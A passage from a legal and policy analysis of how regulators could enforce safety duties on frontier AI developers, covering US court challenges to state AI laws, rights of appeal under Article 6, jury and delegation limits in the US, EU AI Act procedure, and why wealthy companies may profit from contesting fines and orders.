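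The company might argue instead that the licence restrains the model's answers. Courts have not settled whether those answers are speech. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression, but Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether that would hold if the platform left the choices to AI. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that algorithms predicting what a user will find interesting are not protected speech, according to *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* (Field, 2026). A language model that writes essays has a stronger claim to protection as speech than a feed that ranks videos.

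If a court did apply the prior-restraint rules, an adequacy standard would make the licence harder to defend. Those rules require clear licensing criteria, because officials with too much discretion could punish views they dislike. In *Freedman v Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court also required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Under ONR's permissioning, by contrast, the licensee bears the burden of proof and any harm from delay.

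The government would answer that it was licensing a dangerous product. New medicines and aircraft designs also need official approval before sale, and nobody seriously treats that as censorship. Limiting the licence to physical dangers, such as biological weapons or attacks on power grids, would support this answer, but extending it to misinformation or political bias would undermine it. Licensing large training runs would be legally safer than licensing release, because training a model communicates nothing to the public.

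In *United States v Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin imposed a prior restraint to protect weapons secrets, stopping a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court reviewed the order. The case is weak authority, but it suggests that a judge with good evidence of a catastrophic risk might be more willing to allow a prior restraint than the general rule implies.

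### Lawsuits against state AI laws

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought the main suits against state laws that regulate AI developers.

| Case | State law | Claims | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xAI v Bonta* | California AB 2013: publish a summary of training data | Compelled speech, taking of trade secrets, vagueness | Judge refused to block the law, March 2026; xAI appealed |
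| *xAI v Weiser* | Colorado SB 24-205: reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness, equal protection | Court paused enforcement; state then repealed the law |
| *xAI v Ellison* | Minnesota HF 1606: no AI tools that create fake nude images of real people | Free speech | Judge refused to block the law, September 2026; appeals court then blocked it temporarily |

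The California law covers many companies besides frontier developers. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians must publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop it. xAI sued at the end of December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The judge agreed that xAI could sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the company's trade-secrets claim too abstract.

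The court criticised xAI for its "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). It also denied an injunction on xAI's vagueness claim, because xAI had not shown that it would probably win. The case was before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026, when the Knight Institute filed a brief in support of transparency (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

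Colorado's law was much closer to an adequacy duty. It required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June. It argued that Colorado was forcing it to retrain its chatbot, Grok, to express the state's opinions on fairness, and was regulating conduct in other states.

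xAI's vagueness claim focused on terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "high-risk artificial intelligence system", according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). xAI complained that the law left them undefined. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* quotes statutory definitions of both, so xAI would have had to show that the definitions were too vague. Baker Botts does not list "reasonable care" among the disputed terms. That phrase would have been hard to challenge because judges have applied it in negligence cases for generations.

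The Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later, and the court agreed. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) calls this the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state AI regulation. The department argued only that the law violated equal protection. In its view, Colorado was pushing companies to treat people differently by race and sex while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument is specific to Colorado's law and would be of little use against a duty to prevent cyberattacks.

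No judge appears to have ruled on any of these claims. The court paused enforcement, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), and the state repealed the law and replaced it with a lighter disclosure rule for 2027. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) attributes the repeal to industry pressure and legal challenges. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counts the case as the first victory for the department's AI Litigation Task Force. The suit probably contributed to the repeal, but a working group the governor set up had proposed amendments in March, before xAI sued.

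The task force has other legal theories. Its founding memo mentions unlawful interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. A state could lose on either ground even if its duty were perfectly clear. Neither ground would stop Congress from enacting the same duty nationwide.

A precisely worded law can still face free-speech claims. Minnesota bans tools that create realistic intimate images of real people, with penalties of up to $500,000, and xAI sued, claiming that the law was an overbroad restriction on expression. On 4 September the district judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that he gave no view on whether the company would win.

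The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). By 2 October an appeals court had temporarily blocked the Minnesota law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). A temporary block spares a company the risk of penalties while the case continues, but it is not a final ruling that the law is unconstitutional.

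Other plaintiffs have challenged laws on AI-generated election material. In *Kohls v Bonta*, a satirist and several platforms defeated two California laws in 2025. The judge held that a ban on deceptive election content violated the First Amendment. He also held that a law requiring large platforms to remove such content conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. In April 2025, X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued Minnesota over a state law on AI-generated election material. These laws regulated political speech directly, so the cases are a poor guide to how courts would treat a duty about weapons or hacking.

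No company appears to have sued to block California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, probably because these laws require little that large developers do not already do. Companies also have less reason to challenge a vague law in advance if they can raise the same objections in an enforcement action. A state that replaced these laws with a duty to make models adequately safe should expect a suit before the duty took effect, and would need to have its experts ready by then.

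## Who decides what is adequate, and with what right of appeal

A company can understand a duty and still object to how a regulator enforces it. If the same body writes the standard, finds the breach and sets the penalty, nobody independent considers the company's side, however clearly the duty is worded. ONR comes fairly close to this arrangement, because it wrote LC 11, inspects against it and issues directions under it, but only a criminal court can fine a licensee. The objection in Britain is therefore mostly about orders, whereas companies in the United States have mostly fought over fines.

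### Article 6 and ONR's powers

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal" when an authority decides someone's civil rights or brings a criminal charge. The right extends to companies, and it can cover a licence to start a hazardous activity. In *Benthem v Netherlands* (1985), a garage owner lost his licence to sell liquefied petroleum gas after a health inspector appealed to the Dutch government. The European Court of Human Rights held that he was entitled to have a tribunal decide the dispute, and that none had. A developer that needed a licence to release a model could rely on the same reasoning.

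The regulator doesn't have to be an independent tribunal, as long as the company can appeal the decision to one with enough power to correct it. ONR's improvement and prohibition notices easily meet this test, because an employment tribunal can reconsider the merits. The High Court judgment in *Chilcott v Thermal Transfer Ltd* quotes an earlier judge, who said the tribunal must form its own view while "paying due regard" to the inspector's expertise, rather than just check whether the inspector's opinion was genuine and reasonable.

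ONR's powers under licence conditions are more doubtful, because a company that objects to a direction can only ask ONR for an internal review and then seek judicial review. ONR calls the internal review impartial because the reviewer had no part in the original decision. But Article 6 also requires the reviewer to be independent of both parties, and an ONR employee is not, so the arrangement's lawfulness depends on whether judicial review is enough to satisfy Article 6.

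Two cases show how the European court decides whether judicial review is enough. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), a council ordered a landowner to demolish two buildings. A planning inspector rejected his appeal, and the High Court could overturn the inspector's findings only on limited grounds. The European court accepted this, partly because planning is a specialised field and partly because the inspector had held a proper hearing. In *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006), a board disbelieved a woman's explanation for claiming housing benefit late. The board included councillors from the authority that would have to pay the benefit. Whether her explanation was true was a simple question of fact that needed no expertise. Judicial review could not reopen it, so the court found a breach.

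A developer whose release was stopped could draw on both cases. Whether a model's safeguards are good enough is a specialist judgement, as in *Bryan*, but whether the developer ran a promised test is a question of fact, closer to *Tsfayo*. The developer could add that *Bryan* relied on a hearing with procedural protections much like a court's. ONR's procedure, by contrast, offers a meeting with the Chief Nuclear Inspector and the officials who made the decision.

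British judges would probably accept judicial review as a sufficient way to challenge the regulator's technical judgement, provided that they examined disputed facts closely. In *Alconbury* (2001), the House of Lords allowed ministers to decide planning appeals on the same basis. The developer would still want someone to weigh its evidence again, whereas a court on judicial review normally considers only whether the regulator acted lawfully and rationally. The developer could ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime, but a judge would be reluctant to allow the release of a model that a safety regulator considered dangerous.

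### The OCS dispute over HSE's fees

A facilities company, OCS Group, used the objection successfully against the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) without getting a final ruling. Under its Fee for Intervention scheme, which began in 2012, HSE charges companies for its inspectors' time when an inspector thinks they are in "material breach" of safety law. A company that disagreed could take the matter to a panel of two HSE representatives and one independent person (SHP). If it lost, it also had to pay £129 an hour for the panel's work (National Law Review).

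OCS accepted the principle of the fees but argued that HSE was acting as "prosecution, judge and jury". In September 2016, Mr Justice Kerr allowed OCS's claim for judicial review to go ahead. He thought it arguable that HSE was unlawfully "judge in its own cause", according to Temple Garden Chambers (2017), whose barrister represented OCS. HSE settled shortly before the hearing. It withdrew its findings against OCS, paid the company's costs and agreed to introduce a new process by 1 September 2017.

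HSE promised that the new process would be "fully independent", as Pinsent Masons reported at the time. Disputes now go to a panel chaired by a lawyer, with two other members who have practical experience of managing health and safety. HSE kept the fees and its inspectors' power to find a breach.

The case is weak authority because the judge decided only that OCS had an arguable point. It is still a warning for ONR, which reissued its internal review procedure in January 2023 without requiring any outsider to take part in the decision. ONR is in a better position than HSE was in one respect, because its licensees pay for their regulation whether or not they have broken the law, so it gains much less from finding a breach. An AI regulator could avoid most of this argument by putting outsiders on its review panel from the start, which would cost little compared with defending a claim from a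 frontier developer.

### Jury trials for American fines

The Seventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution preserves the right to a jury in federal civil cases of the kind that common-law courts used to hear. The Securities and Exchange Commission decided in-house that a hedge fund manager had committed fraud, and fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury because the claim resembled common-law fraud and the penalty was meant to punish.

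The Court recognises an exception for "public rights", disputes that the government has traditionally settled without the courts, such as those over immigration or public benefits. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), it applied the exception to workplace-safety fines. The Court didn't overrule that case in *Jarkesy* but distinguished it, because the safety rules were novel and the fraud alleged in *Jarkesy* was an old common-law claim (Federalist Society). Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Third Circuit Holds DOL Enforcement Action Against Employer Unconstitutional* (2025) reads *Jarkesy* as narrowing the exception considerably.

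If an AI law requires "reasonable care", the term's long history in negligence law helps protect it from vagueness challenges, but also makes a fine for breaching the duty look like a common-law claim that needs a jury. A fine for failing to file an incident report has no obvious common-law counterpart, so an agency would have a better chance of imposing it in-house.

Appeals courts then disagreed about fines from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Mobile carriers had sold their customers' location data through intermediaries, and in 2018 journalists exposed serious abuses. A Missouri sheriff had reportedly tracked phones by uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant. The FCC decided that the carriers had failed to take "reasonable steps" to keep the data confidential, which is in effect an adequacy duty. In 2024, it fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T about $57 million,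 Verizon about $47 million and Sprint about $12 million.

The Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's penalty because the FCC had found the facts and decided guilt without a jury. The Second and D.C. Circuits upheld the other three carriers' penalties, noting that the government would have to win a fresh trial before it could force a carrier to pay.

In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed with the Second Circuit. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that an FCC penalty order does not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC cannot seize assets, charge interest or hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The Justice Department has to sue to collect the penalty, and the jury decides the case without giving any weight to the FCC's findings. Justice Thomas agreed about the jury right but would have given the carriers their money back, because they had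 paid believing they had to.

An AI agency could copy this model, but its penalty order would be closer to an ONR enforcement letter that names a sum than to a fine. The carriers received notices in 2020 and final orders in 2024, and the government would have had until 2029 to sue if they had not paid. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) says that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to be sued, and that the Justice Department might decline to bring a case the agency wanted.

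Congress could also let the company choose between an agency hearing and a jury trial, so that a company choosing the hearing would waive the jury voluntarily. Or it could let the agency take its own cases to court without relying on the Justice Department. States have more freedom because the Seventh Amendment does not bind them, although their own constitutions may guarantee juries. *Jarkesy* matters little for California in any case, because its Attorney General already has to enforce SB 53 in court.

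Orders to change or withdraw a model should be less vulnerable to legal challenge than fines, because courts historically granted injunctions without a jury. But *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a case in which a court relied on *Jarkesy* to overturn a Federal Trade Commission order against misleading advertising, even though no fine was at stake. The article criticizes such rulings as overreach, though its author works for a group that filed a brief on the FCC's side.

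A case about a vegetable farm could further narrow the government's options. In 2019, a Labor Department judge ordered Sun Valley Orchards to pay $556,745 in back wages and penalties over its treatment of foreign workers in 2015, according to Townhall's *The Prosecutor Shouldn't Also Wear the Robe* (2026), a column that sides with the farm. The Third Circuit held that the claims belonged in federal court from the start. The government replies that the workers came on special visas and that immigration is a public right.

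KJZZ's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026) reports that the justices seemed divided when they heard the case in November 2026. The government's lawyer called a rule requiring all civil penalties to go through federal courts "the nuclear option". A ruling is likely by the end of June 2027. If the farm wins on broad grounds, an AI agency would have little legal basis for imposing fines itself except the companies' consent.

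### Who interprets "adequate" after Loper Bright

A court hearing a case against a developer must decide whose reading of the statute to follow. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo*, and judges must now interpret statutes using their independent judgement (Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024)).

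The end of *Chevron* deference matters less for adequacy duties than one might expect. The Court accepted that Congress sometimes gives agencies discretion deliberately, and Cato Institute quotes its examples of words that do so, "appropriate" and "reasonable". "Adequate" looks much like them. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that *Chevron* never governed this kind of discretion. The court must ensure that the agency stays within the limits Congress set and reasons sensibly.

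Who decides what is adequate depends partly on how the statute is worded. If it says only that developers must take adequate precautions, a judge could decide that its meaning is a question for the court. The agency could still sue and call experts, but it would have to persuade the judge or jury each time. If the statute instead requires the precautions that the agency determines to be adequate, Congress has plainly given the choice to the agency.

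Under the first wording, the regulator gives up deference but may face a weaker fair notice defence. In *Wyndham*, the hotel group was entitled to less precise notice because the court was interpreting the statute itself.

### Whether Congress can delegate so much

If the agency makes the choice, it can face a different objection, that Congress has given away its power to make law. Allstates Refractory Contractors, which OSHA had fined $10,000 after a catwalk injury in 2019, made this objection to OSHA's power to set workplace standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate". Those words closely resemble the power of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, to attach whatever licence conditions it considers "necessary or desirable" for safety. Nobody can challenge ONR's power on this ground, because Parliament may delegate as broadly as it likes.

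American courts require Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In the Sixth Circuit's *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su* (2023), two of the three judges found one in OSHA's statute. OSHA may regulate only workplaces, a standard must address a safety risk that requires action, and the Supreme Court has read the statute to exclude measures that are not economically or technologically feasible. The majority noted that the Supreme Court had upheld powers to set "just and equitable" prices and to license radio stations in the "public interest". The Court had found an unlawful delegation only twice, both times in 1935.

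The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2024. Justice Thomas dissented, calling OSHA's power perhaps the broadest in federal law (*Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su*, 2024). He counted at least five justices who had shown interest in reconsidering the test. In 2025, when the Court next had the chance, it rejected a challenge to an FCC levy by six votes to three (SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*). Two of the five justices on Thomas's list, Roberts and Kavanaugh, voted with the majority.

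An AI agency could set binding standards under a broad power for now, but Congress would be wise to limit that power in the statute. The statute could require the agency to find a significant risk of a named harm, such as a biological attack, before setting a standard, and to choose only feasible measures. The agency can't supply these limits itself, because the Supreme Court has held that an agency can't fix a statute that delegates too much by limiting its own power. If the Court tightened its test for delegation, Congress could still put the duty in the statute and leave judges to apply it, as it did with the general duty clause.

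### A developer's rights in the European Union

The European Commission combines more of these powers than any American agency would. It investigates developers, decides whether they have broken the AI Act and fines those that have. To compensate, the Act gives developers procedural rights and court review. Before imposing a fine under Article 101, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and let it respond. The Commission must also show that the developer broke the law intentionally or negligently, and take into account any commitments it has made under the code of practice.

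The developer can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, where the lower court, the General Court, hears such cases first. The Act gives the judges "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They already have this power in competition law. In 2018, the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android operating system, and in 2022 the General Court upheld most of the decision but reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

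This probably satisfies Article 6 as well. In *Menarini v Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a €6 million fine from the Italian competition authority because the courts could review it fully and change the amount. Parliament could rely on the same case if it wanted a British AI regulator to impose fines.

An order to restrict or recall a model gets weaker review than a fine, although it could cost the developer far more. The judges can annul the order if the Commission exceeded its powers, broke the rules of procedure or made a clear error, but they cannot replace it with their own decision. In competition cases, they check that the Commission's evidence is accurate and supports its conclusions, and otherwise allow it some discretion on complex technical questions.

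The developer has a right to be heard before such an order, normally with at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. It can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of issuing an order. If that fails, it can ask the court to suspend the order, but it must show that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales do not usually count, because money can make up for them later.

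Britain made a similar choice for its digital markets regime. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a large technology company can appeal against a fine on the merits, but most other decisions of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can be challenged only by judicial review. ONR's arrangements have much the same effect. The usual justification is that a court should not take over an expert regulator's judgement about the future. Another is that judicial review is faster than an appeal on the merits.

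### How long a hearing takes

A merits appeal takes longer because the tribunal has to hear the evidence itself. In *Pricewatch Limited v Andrew Gausden*, the company appealed to the Employment Tribunal in 2015 against two improvement notices, and the tribunal gave its judgment in January 2017. More than a year later, the judge apologised for another delay over costs and called the tribunals "seriously under-resourced".

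Judicial review can be quicker. When Meta challenged a CMA order to sell Giphy, a library of animated images, the specialist tribunal ruled in June 2022, six and a half months after the order. Meta won on one procedural point, but the CMA reconsidered and ordered the sale again that October.

| Challenge | What the court or tribunal could do | Time from the order to the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Pricewatch, safety notices | Decide the merits | More than a year |
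| Chevron, safety notice | Decide the merits, followed by two appeals on the law | Almost five years |
| Meta, order to sell Giphy | Judicial review | Six and a half months |
| Google, Android fine | Revise the fine | Four years and two months |

These are individual cases rather than averages, and three of them involved companies that could pay for long legal proceedings. Even so, all four took much longer than the time between frontier model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, or about one every two months. At that pace, it would have released three more models by the end of a case like Meta's, and at least six by the end of one like Pricewatch's.

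Whether the order stays in force during an appeal may therefore matter more than which tribunal hears it. If an appeal suspended the order, as it does with an improvement notice, the developer could sell the model for most of its commercial life and then lose. If the order stayed in force, the developer could win after a year, when the model was no longer worth releasing. Judicial review shortens the wait but does not remove either problem.

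A better compromise would be to keep the order in force and give the developer a merits appeal within a few weeks, roughly as Policy Exchange has proposed for nuclear construction. The tribunal would need technical members and strict limits on evidence, though a developer with thousands of test results would complain about the limits. It would also help if the tribunal ruled on the safeguards a developer uses across its models, because a decision about one version's filters could be out of date within months.

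## How a wealthy developer can resist an enforcement case

A developer can gain from fighting a regulator even if it expects to lose. If it can keep selling a model while the case continues, it may earn more in those months than the case costs. How much it gains depends on the penalty, the length of the case and whether the regulator's order takes effect in the meantime.

### When resisting pays

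In a simple model, a company that cares only about money resists when:

profit kept during the appeal > legal cost + likely added penalty

The profit includes only what the order would have taken away. The added penalty is the extra amount the company risks by fighting, beyond what it would owe for the original breach anyway, multiplied by the chance of having to pay that extra amount. For example, if EDF had contested the Dungeness B charge and lost, it would have forfeited its guilty-plea discount and probably paid £800,000 instead of £533,333.

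The penalties in AI laws look small beside the revenue of the largest developers. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million, the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53, in about eight minutes. The EU AI Act's ceiling of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.95 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. But the Act uses revenue from the previous financial year, so if a company's revenue had grown fivefold since then, the ceiling would equal only about two days of its current revenue.

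Suppose a regulator orders a developer of this size to switch off a feature that brings in 1% of its revenue, half of it profit. The order would cost the company $325 million a year, or about $27 million a month. Suppose also that an appeal would take a year and cost $20 million in legal fees. These figures are invented to illustrate what matters most.

| During the appeal | Profit kept in a year | Legal cost plus likely added penalty | When resisting starts to pay |
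|---|---|---|---|
| Order suspended; added penalty of $1 million | $325 million | $21 million | After about 24 days |
| Order suspended; one-in-ten chance of an extra $1.95 billion | $325 million | $215 million | After about eight months |
| Order suspended; even chance of an extra $1.95 billion | $325 million | $995 million | After about three years |
| Order in force; added penalty of $1 million | None | $21 million | Only if the company has a good enough chance of winning |

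If the order stays in force during the lawsuit, the company earns nothing from delay and gains only if it wins. A win after a year would be worth $325 million if the feature had another year of sales left, so about a one-in-fifteen chance of winning would justify the cost. If a newer product had replaced the feature by then, winning would be worth almost nothing. Keeping orders in force therefore won't stop companies from suing, but it removes the reward for prolonging a hopeless case.

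The model also applies before there is an order to appeal. A company under investigation can usually keep operating as before, so it gains from every month that the regulator spends collecting evidence.

### How two data-breach fines shrank

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had this problem with British Airways (BA). Data protection law required the airline to keep personal data with "appropriate security". In June 2018, an attacker logged in as a cargo contractor's employee, whose account BA had not protected with a second login check. The attacker then found an administrator's password in an unencrypted file. For 15 days that summer, card details that customers typed into BA's website also went to the attacker. ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020) estimates that the attack potentially exposed the data of about 430,000 people.

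In July 2019 the ICO proposed to fine BA £183.39 million and the hotel group Marriott £99.2 million, the latter over a breach in the systems of Starwood, a chain Marriott had bought. The final fines in October 2020 were far smaller, and Marriott's was £18.4 million. The Marriott figures come from Boardman's *Information Commissioner fines Marriott International Inc. £18.4 million*.

| Stage | British Airways | Marriott |
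|---|---|---|
| Proposed fine | £183.39 million | £99.2 million |
| New figure before discounts | £30 million | £28 million |
| After 20% off for mitigating factors | £24 million | £22.4 million |
| After a further cut because of Covid-19 | £20 million | £18.4 million |

The pandemic made little difference to the fines. The ICO thought BA could pay without hardship, but took off £4 million under its Covid policy. The 20% discounts rewarded the companies for their response to the attacks. BA had told its customers promptly, offered to refund their losses and improved its security. Marriott had made similar efforts to help its guests.

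The new figures account for 94% of BA's cut and 88% of Marriott's. According to JD Supra's *What Might The BA And Marriott Fines Tell Us*, the ICO based both originally proposed fines on a draft internal procedure that focused on turnover. BA objected that this unpublished procedure had no basis in the statute, and in December 2019 the ICO agreed not to use it in BA's case. Mishcon de Reya infers that this was the reason for the lower fine, though the ICO did not say so. Simmons & Simmons' *British Airways penalty* concludes that companies will now know it is worth "vigorously contesting the calculation of any fine".

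After the ICO proposed the fine, BA raised eleven main objections and supplied a great deal of new technical information. The ICO had to consider all this to be fair to BA, and wrote that doing so took "time and considerable resources". It came so close to its six-month legal deadline that it needed BA to agree to an extension. In return, it gave BA another chance to comment on a draft. The ICO issued the final notice 25 months after BA reported the attack.

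The ICO also depended on BA to explain what had happened inside BA's network. BA's experts first suggested one way the attacker might have escaped from the restricted system for remote workers. BA later offered another explanation, and never conclusively established how the attacker had done it. The ICO did not accuse BA of hiding anything, and praised its cooperation. But a frontier developer would have the same advantage over its regulator, and might be the only one able to rerun the model to test a disputed explanation. An AI regulator should be able to make the developer preserve the model and its records as soon as an investigation opens.

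BA had less success arguing that the rules on fines were too vague. The ICO replied that a company needs to know which factors count, but not exactly how much weight each will get. It also kept its finding that BA's security had been inadequate. Neither company admitted liability, and Marriott International (2020) said it did not intend to appeal. BA's final fine equalled about 14 hours of its 2017 turnover.

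The ICO's procedure, as well as the companies' wealth, helps explain why the fines fell. The ICO had calculated the original figures using a procedure it had never published, and a court might also have rejected them. A smaller company could have made the same objection, though it would have struggled to pay for so many rounds of argument. The ICO published draft guidance with a turnover-based starting point only a week before it fined BA. An AI regulator could avoid this particular defeat by publishing its method before its first case.

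### Ofcom and companies that will not pay

Some companies have ignored fines from Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of risks and take proportionate measures against them. Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told MPs in October 2026 that companies had paid only two of its eleven fines, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. One of the nine unpaid fines was under appeal and another was not yet due. The fines totalled about £7 million, and the largest was £1.35 million (LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*).

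The American forum 4chan has resisted enforcement most openly. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it £520,000, mostly for having no age checks, and threatened further penalties of up to £800 a day. 4chan's lawyer replied with a cartoon of a hamster, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* (2026). At its reported revenue rate, Anthropic would earn enough to cover an £800 daily penalty in less than a second.

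4chan also sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C. The judge remarked that if Ofcom tried to collect a fine in the United States, 4chan could ask American courts for protection. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026) takes this as a sign that Ofcom would fail, but he is 4chan's lawyer and the remark is not a ruling. Still, Dawes conceded that Ofcom would not recover every fine if foreign courts obstructed it.

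A frontier developer with staff and customers in London would find it much harder to ignore a British regulator than 4chan does, because it would have assets a court could seize and contracts it wanted to keep. A developer that sold to British users entirely from abroad could ignore the regulator as 4chan does, so the location of a company's assets may matter more than its wealth.

Some companies change their services even when they refuse to pay. Of the nine companies that had not paid, two had introduced age checks and four had blocked British users. The other three were still available in Britain and had not dealt with the risks. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that another pornography provider had introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000. However, Nation.Cymru's *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* reports that Ofcom's own review found no significant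 change in the share of children who encountered harmful content in the first nine months of the child safety duties.

### Threats to withdraw a product

Blocking British users also weakens Ofcom's legal position. Ofcom can ask a court to restrict a service or cut off its income, but only while the service is breaking its duties. Griffiths (2026) asked Parliament on Ofcom's behalf, in *Online Safety Act*, to make an unpaid fine sufficient grounds for such an order, and to allow orders against services that have withdrawn but could easily return.

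A pornography site that withdraws from Britain at least stops exposing the children Ofcom is responsible for protecting. But if a developer withdraws a model that can help with cyberattacks, somebody abroad could still use it against a British hospital, so Britain would still face much of the risk after losing the product. This makes a developer's threat to leave more worrying for the regulator, especially if hospitals or government departments already depend on the model.

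Such threats are also easy to make, but carrying them out is expensive. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. Withdrawal makes financial sense only if complying would cost more than the company earns in that market. A threat to leave the whole EU is therefore less credible than a threat to leave one small country or to hold back a single feature.

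### Legal challenges by the largest platforms

The largest platforms have mostly gone to court instead. Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act* quotes Ofcom describing its situation as "a highly litigious environment". The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought the first challenge because it feared that Ofcom would put the site in the category with the heaviest duties. The foundation lost, but in July 2026 Ofcom decided that Wikipedia did not currently belong in that category. Other companies are now appealing against their own classification.

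In February 2026 Ofcom demanded detailed figures from Meta, TikTok and X on the content they had removed and how many users had seen it before removal. X claimed answering would cost it millions of pounds. The High Court rejected the companies' challenge on 30 October, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*. Rebel News, a partisan outlet, quotes the judges in *Ofcom need not name a 'specific task' to demand platform data* as holding that Ofcom did not need a specific task in mind before asking for information. It also reports that they found the companies' evidence of the burden too thin.

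That ruling would help an AI regulator with similar statutory powers, because the regulator could ask for test results before it knew what was wrong. But ignoring such a request needs to carry a serious penalty. Ofcom's published fines for ignoring its information requests have been between £5,000 and £50,000, which would hardly deter a frontier developer with something to hide.

In a second case, Meta is challenging Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue to calculate both its fees and the maximum fine, which is normally 10% of that revenue. Ofcom answers that worldwide revenue sets only the maximum, and that any fine must be proportionate (UA.News' *Meta challenges Ofcom’s methodology for fees and fines in Britain*). The High Court heard the case in October and had not ruled by the end of the month. If Meta wins, the largest companies will face much lower maximum fines before Ofcom has fined any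 of them.

Challenges to the European Commission's decisions often take longer. Each case below concerns competition law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online safety, or the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the market power of large platforms.

| Decision | Result for the company | Time from decision to ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Google, €2.42 billion fine over shopping results (2017) | Lost in both EU courts | Seven years and two months |
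| Google, €1.49 billion fine over search advertising (2019) | Won | Five and a half years |
| Amazon, stricter online safety duties as a very large platform (2023) | Lost in the General Court | Two years and seven months |
| Meta and TikTok, fees for their own supervision (2023) | Won | One year and ten months |
| ByteDance, TikTok's owner, restrictions on large platforms (2023) | Lost in the General Court | Ten months |
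| Meta, TikTok and X, Ofcom's information demands (2026) | Lost | Eight and a half months |

These cases show that a company may fight for years even when delay gains it little. In 2017 the Commission gave Google 90 days to change its shopping results, and the court case did not suspend that order. But the fine was so large that even a small chance of recovering it justified the legal fees. Because this is a selection of prominent cases, it does not show how often companies win.

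Amazon did win a delay of six months. The Digital Services Act required it to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site, and Amazon argued that the archive would reveal confidential information. A judge suspended the duty in September 2023 while Amazon's case continued, but the Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2024.

Some of the longest delays come before the decision. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and took two years to fine it €120 million. Keeping an order in force during an appeal does not help at that stage. The regulator needs the power to stop a dangerous activity while it is still investigating, as ONR can with prohibition notices. Ofcom has suggested a similar power for urgent cases, because going through the courts, as it must now, is slow.

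### Paying for regulators and keeping their staff

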